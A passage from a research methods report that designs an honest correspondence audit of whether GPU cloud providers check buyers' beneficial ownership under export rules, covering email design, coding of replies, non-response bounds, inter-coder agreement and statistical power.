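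Company age is the hardest characteristic to arrange honestly, because the team can't form a company that is already five years old. It would have to borrow established companies from partners, such as a research institute with a small trading company. New companies are easy to form, but the team would need a fresh set for each round of emails, because a company that was one month old in the first round would be four months old in a second round three months later. With one established and one new company in each of four countries per round, the team would need four established companies and two sets of four new ones, or twelve in total.

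A salesperson who looks up an established company may find years of accounts and old web pages. The measured effect of age will include the effect of these records, which is realistic because they are much of the reason age matters to a provider. Other differences between the companies would confuse the result. The bank researchers gave each company a random four-letter acronym as its name, checked that nobody already knew the name, and gave it a matching email domain, as Findley and colleagues describe. A compute study could do the same and add a plain one-page website in the same style for all twelve companies.

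For the low-risk countries, the team could reuse Australia and New Zealand, the bank study's baseline. It would need different higher-risk countries, because a country's reputation for corruption has little to do with who ends up using a chip. Malaysia and Singapore are better candidates, as two of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for what Morrison Foerster call diversion risks. A company from either is a lawful customer, so a provider has no reason to turn it away, but it does have reason to ask whether the company has a parent in Shenzhen. A company registered in China would be a much stronger sign of risk, but a provider might need a licence to fill its larger order, and the law may limit what researchers can ask for on its behalf.

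All four countries normally require a company to have a director who lives locally, though New Zealand also accepts some who live in Australia. The team would need a colleague in each country to serve as director, since hiring a nominee would add a warning sign that the team didn't mean to test.

A company's country will probably have only a small effect, because banks barely distinguished between companies from different countries and many respectable technology firms are based in Singapore.

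### What the email would say

A base enquiry might read as follows, with the parts that vary in italics.

> Hello,
>
> I work for (company name), *a New Zealand company*. *We set up the company in March 2019.* *Its owner is (full name).* We test open-source language models, and our team has run research projects worth more than $3 million over the past five years.
>
> We are comparing providers. What would you charge for *64 H100s* for three months? Our start date is flexible, and if you have nothing free at the moment we would still like to know how your process works.
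>
> What would you need from us before we could sign a contract?
>
> Kind regards,
>
> (researcher's real name)

| Feature | Lower-risk version | Higher-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Country | "a New Zealand company" or "an Australian company" | "a Malaysian company" or "a Singaporean company" |
| Age | "We set up the company in March 2019." | "We set up the company last month." |
| Owner | "Its owner is (full name)." | No sentence about the owner |
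| Order | "64 H100s" | "768 H100s" |

One version names the owner but doesn't offer a passport, because a provider that was offered one would have no need to ask, and the study would record a careful firm as careless. The other version leaves out the owner, as an ordinary buyer might, without demanding secrecy. This is a much milder signal than the one in the bank study, where the owner refused to be identified. If the provider then asks who owns the company, the study already has its result, and the researcher answers truthfully.

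A salesperson may distrust a new company only because it might not pay, so every email includes the same line about past projects. The figure in it has to be true of the people involved. The line won't remove doubts about payment altogether, particularly for an order worth millions.

The large order makes the audit harder to conduct honestly. The bank researchers wanted accounts, but the audit team does not want 768 chips. The email therefore asks for a price without saying that the team plans to buy. This avoids a false statement, though a salesperson will naturally take the email as interest. If the team can arrange it, it would be better to work with an organisation that is shopping for a cluster of that size, such as a group of universities.

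Many small providers don't own 768 H100s, so their failure to reply to an order that large would not be evidence of screening. Only firms that appear to have the capacity should receive the large order. If 60 firms qualify and half of their emails ask for it, the study would send only 60 large enquiries, so it would measure the effect of order size much less precisely than the effect of age.

Shortage affects small orders as well. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. A refusal may therefore mean only that the provider has nothing to sell. The flexible start date and the question about process are meant to get an answer even from sold-out providers. A harmless email beforehand, asking whether the provider rents H100s to foreign customers and has any available, would help to separate sold-out providers from the rest. It would also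 show which providers answer strangers at all.

The last question in the email is deliberately vague, to test whether a provider brings up ownership unprompted. If the reply doesn't mention documents, the researchers send a second message asking about them directly, as in the shell-company audit. The study would then measure both what each provider's staff volunteer and what they say when asked. If the first email asked for a list of documents, the study couldn't measure what staff volunteer.

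Some providers offer a contact form but no email address. Forms often ask for the company's size, country and budget. Researchers have to answer truthfully, which may give the salesperson facts that providers contacted by email never see. Researchers should record which channel they used for each provider and compare providers contacted through the same channel.

Researchers should also check that readers notice the sentences that vary. Findley and colleagues planned to telephone some of the banks afterwards to find out. A cheaper test is to show the emails to a few former cloud salespeople before the audit and ask what they remember about the customer.

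### Who gets which email, and when

Four features with two versions each give 2⁴ = 16 possible buyer profiles. Since each feature varies independently, every email helps to measure the effect of every feature that varies for that provider. Of 600 emails, 300 come from new companies and 300 from established ones, regardless of their other features. But no single profile appears often, so researchers could learn little about, for instance, new Malaysian companies that don't name their owner.

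Varying the warning signs separately seems better than comparing only two profiles, one with all the signs and one with none. The two-profile design would have the best chance of finding some effect, and its all-signs profile would resemble the terrorism profile in the shell-company audit, which produced that study's clearest result. But it would not show which signs had mattered, and a regulator needs to know that when deciding what to tell providers to look for.

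Each provider would receive one email from a new company and one from an established company, in random order, which allows a comparison of each firm with itself. If b is the number of providers that ask only the new company for proof of ownership, c the number that ask only the established one, and n the number of providers, then

effect of age = (b − c) ÷ n

If 60 of 300 providers ask only the new company and 30 ask only the established one, the effect is (60 − 30) ÷ 300, or 10 percentage points. Some of those 90 providers will have given different answers only because a different salesperson was on duty, but this should happen about equally in both directions and so largely cancel out. The draft of the bank study did not make this comparison in its main tests, although its researchers had approached each bank three times.

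The team would sort providers into blocks of similar firms, then randomly assign emails within each block. The useful divisions are probably type of provider, region, whether the firm has capacity for the large order, and whether it answered the harmless email. Further divisions would leave blocks of only two or three firms.

The team would send each provider the two emails three months apart, as in the bank study, which should be long enough for most salespeople to forget the first. Within each round, the team would spread the emails over about four weeks, or about 15 each working day. The first round should start after February 17, 2027, the licence deadline under the new rule, so that providers have time to settle their procedures. If the rules change again between rounds, the comparison of new and established companies will still be valid, because both kinds of company write in each round.

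The team should register its plan before sending the first email. The plan would name one main outcome, whether the provider asks for proof of ownership, and one main comparison, between new and established companies. With four features and several possible outcomes, some result is likely to look significant by chance, and the shell-company publications show how much that can confuse the published record. The plan should also define a compliant reply. Findley and colleagues loosened their definition partly in response to early results, and a small pilot could have prompted them to do so sooner. A public plan would warn the providers, but some registries will keep a plan private for several years.

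### The small purchase study

The purchase study would cover perhaps 100 providers with self-service websites, including the marketplaces. Researchers would make two purchases from each, one as an established company from Australia or New Zealand and one as a new company from Malaysia or Singapore. Changing both age and country at once makes sense because the main aim is to learn how often websites screen anybody. If a site treats the two companies alike, neither feature mattered much. If it treats them differently, its pages may show which answer triggered the extra check.

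The tester signs up with true details, rents one AI chip and saves a screenshot of every page. If a new account's quota is too low to rent a chip, the tester requests an increase and gives the real reason. If a site asks for identity documents, the tester supplies genuine ones and continues, since further checks may follow. If the site refuses to proceed, the tester stops.

On the rented machine, the tester runs a published benchmark on a small open-source language model, then deletes the files and closes the account. The job is harmless and matches what the company says it does. The job should be the same every time, in case a provider monitors how customers use its chips.

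Using a company card complicates the results. The new company must open a bank account to get one, so a bank will already have checked the company, and a compute provider may be relying on that, reasonably or not. Researchers can't tell whether a provider trusts the bank's checks or has never thought about them, but they can record which sites accept cards that carry no company name.

Testers should connect from their real locations. Findley and colleagues explain that assistants in the bank study used virtual private networks, which make internet traffic appear to come from another place, so that their emails seemed to come from the company's home country. Testing compute providers this way would be a mistake, because providers use login addresses to help work out who a customer is, and a tester who disguised one would no longer be a truthful buyer.

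Purchases on this scale are probably practical. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) draws on hands-on testing of more than 80 GPU clouds. But those providers knew who SemiAnalysis was and wanted a good rating, so they welcomed its testers much more warmly than they would an unknown company from Kuala Lumpur.

For firms in both parts, the researchers should make the purchases after the emails. They could then compare what a salesperson asked for with what the same firm's website required. A firm might require a chart of the corporate group to rent 64 chips but only a payment card to rent one. That could be sensible if the website also limits how much an unverified customer can rent, so the tester should record any limit the site states.

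Neither part shows what happens between the first reply and the signing of a large contract, which may be when the most serious checks take place. The team could take a small random group of the 64-chip enquiries further, to a call and a draft contract, but this would use hours of a salesperson's time on a sale that will never happen. The genuine buyer suggested above could record every document each provider asked for up to signing, but it would be only one buyer, and the team could not randomise its age. After the contract begins, the evidence is in the provider's own files, which an outside enquiry cannot reach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes inspections of allocation logs and billing records, which would cover that stage.

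### Would providers notice?

Detection is a bigger danger here than it was with banks. The bank researchers wrote to about 5,000 institutions worldwide. Here, researchers would write twice to most of the firms in a young industry whose staff change jobs, meet at the same conferences and buy from the same chip suppliers. A salesperson who mentions an odd enquiry from a month-old company to a friend at another provider may learn that the friend received one too.

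Using twelve companies limits the damage. Each new company would write to about 38 providers and each established one to about 75, whereas each company in the bank study sent an average of around 1,300 emails. Different researchers would sign the emails, and the wording would vary, as it did in the bank study.

A reseller with no chips of its own may forward the enquiry to several data centres, including one that has already received the same enquiry directly. This would reveal the study and spoil the comparison, because that data centre's answer would then depend on two emails instead of one. The team should write to resellers in separate weeks, using companies that don't contact any data-centre owners in that round.

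The large orders are the most likely to get people talking, especially when chips are scarce. An unknown buyer asking 300 firms for 768 H100s each might look like a surge in demand. This is another reason to send few large orders.

Before starting, the team should decide what will make it stop. It might pause if three unconnected firms ask whether the enquiry is part of a study, or if anyone posts about it publicly, and then analyse only the replies that arrived before that point. Firms that become suspicious without saying so are harder to spot, but the team can look for signs of this by comparing screening rates in the first and last weeks of a round. These should be about the same because the team emails firms in random order. A marked rise towards the end would suggest that word had spread, although a news story about chip smuggling could have the same effect.

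### When software writes the reply

Language models may write some of the replies by the time anyone runs this study. Firms can already connect them to their sales inboxes to answer questions and pass promising customers to staff. There seems to be no published audit of automated sales replies. However, researchers have used the correspondence method on language models in other roles, and their results suggest several precautions.

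A model's behaviour can change when its developer updates it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models with matched résumés. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, in line with field experiments on human employers, but the bias reversed in later generations. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that findings about a model that a company hosts and updates may soon be out of date. A compute provider that screens customers with such a model could become stricter overnight without anyone there deciding to change the policy. This is a reason to keep each audit round short and to be careful about interpreting a change between rounds as a change of policy.

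Some software can also be given the same test many times. *Prestige over merit* (2025) submitted the same manuscript to a model 50 times for each combination of author, institution and field. This worked because the model kept no record between sessions, whereas an employer who received the same résumé 50 times would realise what was going on. A provider's automated sales agent probably saves each enquiry in a customer database, where a person may look at it, so the safe limit is one email per round, as it is with human staff.

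The format of a test can affect its results as much as its content does. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking appeals side by side. The differences grew several times larger when the researchers disguised the test, which suggests the models had recognised it. An automated sales agent might therefore spot an audit that a busy salesperson would miss. The best protection is to send emails that look like normal enquiries and keep their format fixed once the study begins.

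The researchers should be wary of using a language model to write their emails. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of people answering emails on their phones, every AI feature made the messages longer and more alike. With one of the tools, the average similarity between messages on the same subject rose from 0.676 to 0.749 when people let the AI polish their text, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. Many genuine buyers now write with AI, so a polished email wouldn't attract attention by itself, but two suspiciously similar ones might. It would be safer to have ten people write one version each.

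For each reply, the team should record how long it took to arrive, whether it is labeled as written by software, and whether the same wording appears in other replies from that firm. These clues won't identify every automated answer. The team shouldn't count an automatic "thank you for your message" as a reply, and the bank study also excluded such messages. But if an automated agent quotes a price and lists the documents it needs, the team should count that as the provider's answer, because a real customer would have received the same one.

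## What counts as screening, and what does silence mean?

A compute provider may ask for the wrong person's passport, delay its checks until the contract stage, or never reply. The coding scheme proposed here assigns each approach one of four outcomes and separately records what the provider asked for and when. The results depend as much on how researchers count silent providers as on how they interpret replies. In the invented example below, the same 150 approaches give an unscreened rate of 20, 33 or 40 percent, depending on the denominator. The true rate could be as high as 60 percent.

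### A coding scheme

The four outcomes adapt those of the shell-company and bank studies.

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| No response | The provider sends no answer within three weeks, despite one reminder. Automatic acknowledgements don't count as answers. |
| Refusal | The provider declines to sell to this buyer. |
| Screened offer | The provider is willing to sell and requires proof of the beneficial owner's identity. |
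| Unscreened offer | The provider is willing to sell and does not require that proof. |

An offer here means any sign that a provider is willing to sell, such as a price, and need not be binding. If a provider has sold out but says what it would require from a customer, coders should classify it by those requirements. If it says only that it has no chips, they should mark the refusal as a shortage, because the provider has not judged the buyer.

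These outcomes hide a lot of detail. A provider that wants a registration certificate, a director's passport and a project description would fall into the same group as one that wants only a payment card. Coders should therefore also record each of these items separately:

| What the provider asks for | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| Email address and payment card | Somebody can receive messages and pay |
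| Company registration | The company exists |
| Representative's identity | Who is dealing with the provider |
| Beneficial owner's identity | Who owns or controls the company |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Whether the November 2026 export rule may apply |
| Intended use | Whether the order fits the buyer's stated business |

Coders should not add the items up into a score, because a sales engineer may ask ten questions about the buyer's software to help choose the right machines, and none about who owns the buyer. Under "intended use", coders should also note whether the provider asks if the buyer will rent the chips to others, since Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate their customers' customers where relevant.

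For each item, coders should record whether the provider asks for a statement, a plain copy of a document or a certified copy. The finance studies differed on whether a plain copy was enough, and no US rule appears to settle this for compute providers, so the data should let readers apply either standard.

A provider can make these checks when a customer enquires, signs a contract or first uses the service, or during later monitoring. Egan and Heim's proposal also covers later monitoring, in which a provider would look again if a customer bought much more computing power than its stated project needed. The enquiry study would mostly collect promises about later checks, while the purchase study would let testers see some of those checks happen. Researchers should record promised and observed checks separately.

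### Replies that are hard to classify

Some websites ask only for a payment card. Investigators could probably get a name from the bank that issued it, but the provider doesn't know who owns the buyer, so it can't judge whether the sale needs an export licence. Coders should record the offer as unscreened and note that the card identifies the buyer indirectly. Anyone who thinks the bank's check is enough can then recalculate the rate with these offers counted as screened.

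Like some of the banks, a provider sometimes asks for "your passport" when the representative writing to it doesn't own the company. The researcher should ask a neutral question, such as "Whose passport do you need?", and coders should record the provider's answers before and after that question. If the provider wants only the representative's passport, its offer counts as unscreened, even though it checked someone's identity. This test works only if the representative who signs the emails doesn't own the company.

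A salesperson may also write that "our compliance team will handle that before we sign". The researcher should ask what the team will need. If the answer includes proof of ownership, the reply counts as a screened offer, with the check promised for the contract stage. If the answer stays vague, coders can't tell whether the provider will check ownership, and the study should publish the unscreened rate both with and without such offers. Suppose 150 approaches produce 30 apparently unscreened offers, 10 of which came with vague answers. The unscreened rate is then 20 percent if none of those 10 providers ever checks ownership, and 13 percent if all of them do.

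In the purchase study, a provider may open an account, let the tester start a machine, and suspend the account 40 minutes later until the tester sends identity documents. This provider does screen customers, but late. Coders should record an unscreened sale at first use, a check during monitoring, and the computing power the tester used in between. The amount of computing power is important because a month on a thousand chips would matter far more than an hour on one. If the provider suspends the account without asking for anything, its payment-fraud software may have triggered the suspension, and coders should record a late refusal. Testers would catch more late checks and refusals by leaving the account open and idle for two weeks.

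### One set of replies, several rates

Suppose researchers write to 150 providers and 90 reply. Of these, 45 make screened offers, 15 refuse and 30 make unscreened offers. The other 60 never answer.

| Denominator | Calculation | Unscreened rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 30 ÷ 75 | 40% |
| Replies | 30 ÷ 90 | 33% |
| All providers | 30 ÷ 150 | 20% |
| All providers, if every silent one would have sold unscreened | (30 + 60) ÷ 150 | 60% |

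All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 40 percent describes providers that are willing to sell. The 20 percent is exactly how often this email led to an unscreened offer. It has no missing data, because a buyer who gets no answer has no offer. Silence counts as missing data only if we want to know how many providers would sell without screening if they dealt with the buyer, perhaps after a phone call or an introduction.

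For that question, the data alone give a range. If r is the share of providers that reply and u is the unscreened share of those replies, then

lowest possible rate = u × r

highest possible rate = u × r + (1 − r)

Here r is 60 percent and u is one third, so the range runs from 20 to 60 percent. Its width equals the share of silent providers. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the same formula to election polls and stress that a bigger sample does not narrow the range. If researchers wrote to 1,500 providers, 600 stayed silent and u was still one third, the range would still be 20 to 60 percent.

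The usual margin of error leaves this problem out, because it covers only chance differences in which providers ended up in the sample. With 90 replies, it would be about 10 percentage points either way on the 33 percent figure. Polls have the same weakness in a more extreme form. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 New York Times poll that reached 1,532 respondents after calling more than 113,000 voters. Its reported margin of 2.8 points was calculated as though the other 99 percent of those voters were just like the ones who answered.

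### Narrowing the range

Researchers can narrow the range by making an assumption about the silent providers or collecting more information about them. The harmless email proposed earlier would help with both. Suppose 40 of the 60 silent providers had ignored that email too. If those 40 never sell to strangers, at most 20 silent providers could have made an unscreened offer, and the range shrinks to 20–33 percent.

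The shell-company audit offers some support for such an assumption. In their report for Griffith University, the researchers describe sending a harmless follow-up to firms that had answered none of the earlier emails. More than 90 percent ignored it too, and the researchers conclude that risk had little to do with the silence. But this check missed the most telling cases. A firm that answered a Norwegian consultant and ignored a Yemeni one was screening by silence, yet it never received the follow-up because it had answered one of the emails. The assumption is also riskier for compute, since a provider that never reads its email may still rent to anyone through its website. The purchase study could check this for providers that sell both by email and through a website.

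A better method is to pursue a random sample of the silent providers much harder. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, show how to combine such a follow-up with the worst-case range. Suppose the researchers pick 30 of the 60 silent providers at random and telephone them until 24 answer. Six would sell without proof of ownership and 18 would not, while the last six remain unreachable. The unscreened share of this sample is then between 6 and 12 out of 30, or 20 to 40 percent. Applied to all 60 silent providers, that means 12 to 24 more unscreened offers:

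lowest rate = (30 + 12) ÷ 150 = 28%

highest rate = (30 + 24) ÷ 150 = 36%

Calling 30 providers cut the range from 40 points to 8, before allowing for sampling error in the choice of those 30. The size of the reduction depends on how many providers answer. The bank researchers reached fewer than a quarter of the silent banks they called, and at that rate the range here would still be more than 30 points wide.

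The method also assumes what Coppock and colleagues call "outcome stability", which here means that a provider would give the same answer by phone as by email. It might not, because a salesperson on the phone can ask in passing who owns the company, and a provider that has had three messages from the same buyer may have become keener or more suspicious.

Researchers might also want to know whether a silent provider opened the email. Some studies check this by hiding a tiny image in the message, which the recipient's software downloads when the message is opened. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2026) explain in *Navigating the mismeasurement of intermediary variables in message-based experiments* that security scanners can trigger the download even if nobody reads the email, and that privacy software can block it when somebody does. Researchers can usually identify the scanners, which open a message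 the moment it arrives, but have no simple way to tell when the image was blocked. Cloud companies employ many people who would block such an image, and some who would notice it and wonder why a customer had put it there, so an audit of compute providers is probably better off without one.

### Why comparing only the replies can mislead

Silence also causes a problem when researchers compare two buyer profiles. Suppose the 150 providers in the example heard from an established company, and another 150, chosen at random, heard from a new one. Thirty careful providers in the second group ignore the new company, though they would have screened the established one. The other providers would treat both companies the same way.

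| | Established company | New company |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60 | 90 |
| Refusal | 15 | 15 |
| Screened offer | 45 | 15 |
| Unscreened offer | 30 | 30 |
| Unscreened share of replies | 33% | 50% |
| Unscreened share of all approaches | 20% | 20% |

The new company got no more unscreened offers than the established one, but an analysis of only the replies would show providers being 17 percentage points laxer with new companies. Random assignment made the two groups of 150 providers alike, but the 60 that replied to the new company differ from the 90 that replied to the established one, because the most careful providers did not reply to the new company.

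Something like this seems to have happened with the corruption profile in the shell-company audit. When all emails are counted, it got almost the same share of unscreened offers as the baseline. When only replies are counted, the international data that Findley and colleagues published give shares of 15.7 percent for the baseline and 19.1 percent for the corruption profile. Neither gap is statistically significant, but changing the denominator was enough to widen the gap to more than three points.

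The bias can also hide an effect. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, reanalysed a study in which election officials were emailed a question about voting under Latino or non-Latino white names. Among officials who replied, replies to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Coppock counted non-replies as "not friendly", the gap was 6.1 points and significant. He also found that 9 of 29 employment audits and 7 of 20 audits of legislators had wrongly restricted an analysis to those who responded.

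Coppock's remedy works well for studies of compute providers. Every approach either produces an unscreened offer or doesn't, so researchers can compare that outcome across all approaches without dropping any. They should also publish the effects on all four outcomes. These effects add up to zero, so readers can see which outcomes became more common and which became less common. In the example, silence rises by 20 points, screened offers fall by 20, and the other two outcomes don't change.

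The main outcome proposed earlier, whether a provider asks for proof of ownership, can be misleading on its own. In the example, it falls from 30 to 10 percent for new companies because careful providers were avoiding them, but without the rest of the table the drop would look like carelessness.

Researchers may want to know whether providers that would reply to either company treat the two differently, but an ordinary experiment doesn't show which providers these are. One approach is to assume that being new never makes a provider more likely to reply. All 60 providers that answered the new company would then have answered the established one as well, and half of them made unscreened offers. Of the 90 that answered the established company, about 60 would also have answered the new one, and these could include anywhere from none to all of the 30 that made unscreened offers. Among providers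 that would reply to either company, the established company's rate of unscreened offers is therefore between 0 and 50 percent, and being new raises that rate by between 0 and 50 points.

The assumption is doubtful. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022), a paper on missing outcomes, warns that it is unlikely to hold where several motives affect whether people respond. Some GPU clouds seek start-ups as customers and might answer only the new company. Without the assumption, the range is usually too wide to use. In Coppock's reanalysis, it ran from −66 to +65 points. Background facts about each provider, such as its size, can narrow the range, as *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) demonstrates with a survey experiment.

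Writing to each provider twice offers a simpler solution, because researchers can compare replies from only the providers that answered both companies. Coppock did something similar with pairs of matched officials, and had to assume that both members of a pair would still have replied if they had swapped emails. That assumption is easier to accept with compute providers because the same firm answers both times, though its staff and stock may change in three months. This comparison leaves out providers that screen by not replying, so it should supplement the comparison of all approaches.

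### Do two coders agree?

Two people should code every reply separately, with a third settling disagreements, as in the finance studies. They should not know which company the provider was answering, because a coder who expects providers to be tougher on new companies may interpret an ambiguous sentence to fit that expectation. Before coding begins, someone else can remove company names and quoted text from the replies.

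The study should also publish how often the coders agreed before the third person stepped in. A plain percentage can flatter them, as Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, point out, because two coders will often agree by chance. Suppose each coder decides that 10 of 100 replies ask for the owner's identity, and they agree on 88 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people who each picked 10 replies at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

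kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low score is fair here because only 4 of the 16 flagged replies were flagged by both coders. Many researchers look for about 0.8, though any cutoff is a convention. A low score on one item usually means its rule is unclear, so the team should test the rules on pilot replies and rewrite them before the main study.

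### Checking a machine coder

A study of this size hardly needs a language model to code the replies, though one could do it in minutes. If 360 of 600 emails get a reply, each reply takes ten minutes to code, and two people both code every reply, they need a total of 120 hours. A model would be more useful as a third check for possible mistakes, or in a larger study repeated every year.

The model's errors can matter even when they are few. Suppose 10 of 100 replies ask for the owner's identity, and the model mistakes 5 of them for requests for company documents. It is right 95 percent of the time, but the measured screening rate is half what it should be. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers to check a model's errors separately for each category against a human-coded sample, instead of relying on average accuracy. For an audit, that sample should include many of the rare replies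 and cover both buyer profiles. If the model misses more ownership requests in replies to new companies, the results will show a difference between the profiles that doesn't exist.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how such errors affect research results. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best group of models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, most often by missing a real effect. Models have improved greatly since, so the figure is probably lower now. The study also found that a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect by picking among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions. This finding is less dated, and an audit team should therefore commit to one model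 and one set of instructions in its registered plan.

Desai and colleagues found that social scientists often check machine coding poorly. Of 50 uses of language models in leading journals, 8 had no reported check, and in one case people coded a sample of 50 out of 68,000 posts. They also warn about replies that a model declines to code. People should code these replies, because discarding them may remove a particular kind of reply, such as those with passport details that trigger a privacy filter.

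### Refusing honest customers

A provider that rejects every new company makes no unscreened offers to them, so it gets a perfect score on that measure. But it also turns away honest start-ups that would have been willing to show their documents. Findley and colleagues suspect that banks respond to risk in roughly this way.

Suppose the same new company approaches 100 providers in each of two countries. In the first, 20 make screened offers and 80 refuse or stay silent. In the second, 80 make screened offers, 10 make unscreened offers and 10 refuse. The first country would rank better on unscreened offers, at 0 percent against 10, even though an honest founder could rent from only 20 providers there, compared with 90 in the second. A regulator that published only the unscreened rate would encourage providers to stop serving new firms.

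An audit should therefore also measure false refusals, where a provider turns away an honest buyer who could have passed a reasonable check. It can do this by comparing how each provider responds to an established company and to a new one. If 27 of 150 providers make an offer only to the established company and 9 only to the new one, being new lowers a buyer's chance of an offer by (27 − 9) ÷ 150, or 12 percentage points.

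Not all of those 12 points would reflect excessive caution about identity. A provider may reasonably doubt that a month-old company can pay for 64 H100s for three months, which would cost about $220,000 at the price used earlier. Coders should record any reason the provider gives, such as credit, shortage, country or identity. The researcher could also write back to providers that refused the new company, offer proof of ownership and ask whether it would change the answer. This should wait until after the second round, because doing it earlier could affect how the provider treats the second enquiry. A provider that still refuses on identity grounds has turned away a buyer it could have checked, while one that reconsiders may only have needed more information.

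The audit's buyers are honest, so a provider that refuses them on identity grounds after they have offered proof has wrongly turned away a real customer. An unscreened offer to the same buyers harms nobody, but it matters because a provider that asked nothing about the owner would probably have made the same offer to a buyer it was supposed to stop.

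## How many providers and approaches would a study need?

About 300 providers would be enough to detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points in how they treat new and established companies, as long as each provider hears from both. If researchers wrote to each provider only once, and providers replied as rarely as the banks did, detecting even a 15-point difference would take about 1,470 providers. Viabandwidth's directory, the longer of the two market lists described earlier, contains only 588 operators. Several methods can help researchers learn more from a small market, but they have drawbacks. Even with these methods, a study of this size couldn't rank countries or establish that an individual provider complies.

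### The basic calculation

Researchers who compare two groups of providers can mistakenly report a difference that arose by chance, or miss one that exists. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the risk of the first mistake when there is no real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80 percent, so one study in five would miss the difference. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest difference that a study of a given size would detect with that power.

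Let p₁ be the share of replies to an established company that are unscreened offers, and p₂ the share for a new company. The number of replies needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. If the new company's risk cuts unscreened offers from 50 to 35 percent, then

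n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167

Raising the power to 90 percent would take 223 replies per group. Detecting a fall half as large, from 50 to 42.5 percent, would take about 690, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

A cloud study would need 167 replies in each group, which would take about 735 approaches per group at the bank study's reply rate of 22.7 percent. The finance researchers could send that many because they had thousands of firms to write to. Nanos and colleagues track only 323 GPU clouds, and perhaps 300 firms could sensibly answer the enquiry proposed earlier.

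Even 735 approaches are too few for the safer comparison, which counts every approach and so avoids the bias from excluding providers that don't reply. At the banks' reply rate, 50 and 35 percent of replies equal 11.4 and 7.9 percent of approaches, and this smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The table applies the formula to three reply rates, assuming that providers reply to both companies equally often.

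| Reply rate | Approaches per group, comparing replies only | Approaches per group, comparing all approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 22.7% (banks) | 735 | 1,175 |
| 39% (first shell-company audit) | 430 | 630 |
| 60% (hypothetical) | 280 | 365 |

GPU clouds may well reply more often than banks, since most of them want new customers, but there seem to be no published reply rates for them. Findley and colleagues could use rates from the shell-company audit in their power calculation. They expected 3,000 to 5,000 replies from banks and got 3,532. A compute study would have to guess the rate or run a pilot. A pilot that used up 40 of the 300 firms would measure the rate only to within about 15 percentage points.

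The harmless email asking whether a provider serves foreign customers would be more useful because it goes to every provider. If the team drops the firms that ignore it, the reply rate in the main study should rise and the number of approaches needed should fall, but the results would describe only providers that answer emails from strangers.

### Sending both enquiries to each provider

In a paired design, each provider receives both buyer profiles, and researchers compare its two responses. The standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the providers that treat the two profiles differently and tests whether they favor one profile more often than the other. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, calculate sample sizes for this test using data from an audit of how employers treat applicants with a misdemeanor arrest. They also cover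 outcomes with more than two categories, which would suit a study that distinguishes silence, refusal, screened offers and unscreened offers.

Let D be the share of providers that answer the two companies differently, and d the difference between the two rates. The number of complete pairs needed is about

pairs = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² ÷ d²

Imagine that 20 percent of providers make an unscreened offer only to the established company and 5 percent make one only to the new company. D is then 25 percent and d is 15 points:

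pairs = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.477)² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 85

A paired study of 85 providers can therefore detect the same difference as an unpaired study with 334 replies. Part of the reduction comes from using each provider twice. If a provider's second answer were unrelated to its first, D would be 50 percent and the study would need about 170 pairs. The rest comes from consistency, since most of what makes one provider stricter than another is the same in both rounds and cancels out. But D is hard to know in advance. If 40 percent of providers gave different answers in the two rounds, the study would need nearly 140 pairs to detect the same 15-point difference.

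Unanswered emails further increase the number of providers needed. If the same 22.7 percent of providers answered both emails and the rest answered neither, 85 complete pairs would take about 375 providers. If each email instead had an independent 22.7 percent chance of a reply, only about 5 percent of providers would answer both, and the study would need 1,650. At a reply rate of 60 percent, the range is a manageable 142 to 236.

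Pairing also lets a study count every approach, including those that get no reply. A provider that ignores both companies has treated them alike, so it doesn't affect the test. As long as the same providers stay silent both times, including them barely changes the sample size needed.

The design proposed earlier, which sends two emails to each of 300 providers, looks adequate on these figures. In that example, 60 providers asked only the new company for proof of ownership and 30 asked only the established one, so D is 30 percent and d is 10 points. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 235 pairs, and 300 pairs would give a power of nearly 90 percent.

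#### Carry-over and detection

The first email a provider receives can affect its answer to the second. A salesperson who prepared a quote for a company that then stopped replying may ignore the next small, unfamiliar company that writes. Randomizing the order keeps this from biasing the comparison if both companies' emails affect the next answer equally, because each company writes second to half of the providers.

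Contacting half of the providers in each order doesn't help if one company's email affects later responses more than the other's. Suppose that hearing from the new company first makes a provider 10 percentage points more likely to ask the established company for proof three months later. Half of the providers would hear from the new company first, so the established company's overall rate would rise by 5 points, and a true 10-point effect would be measured as 5 points.

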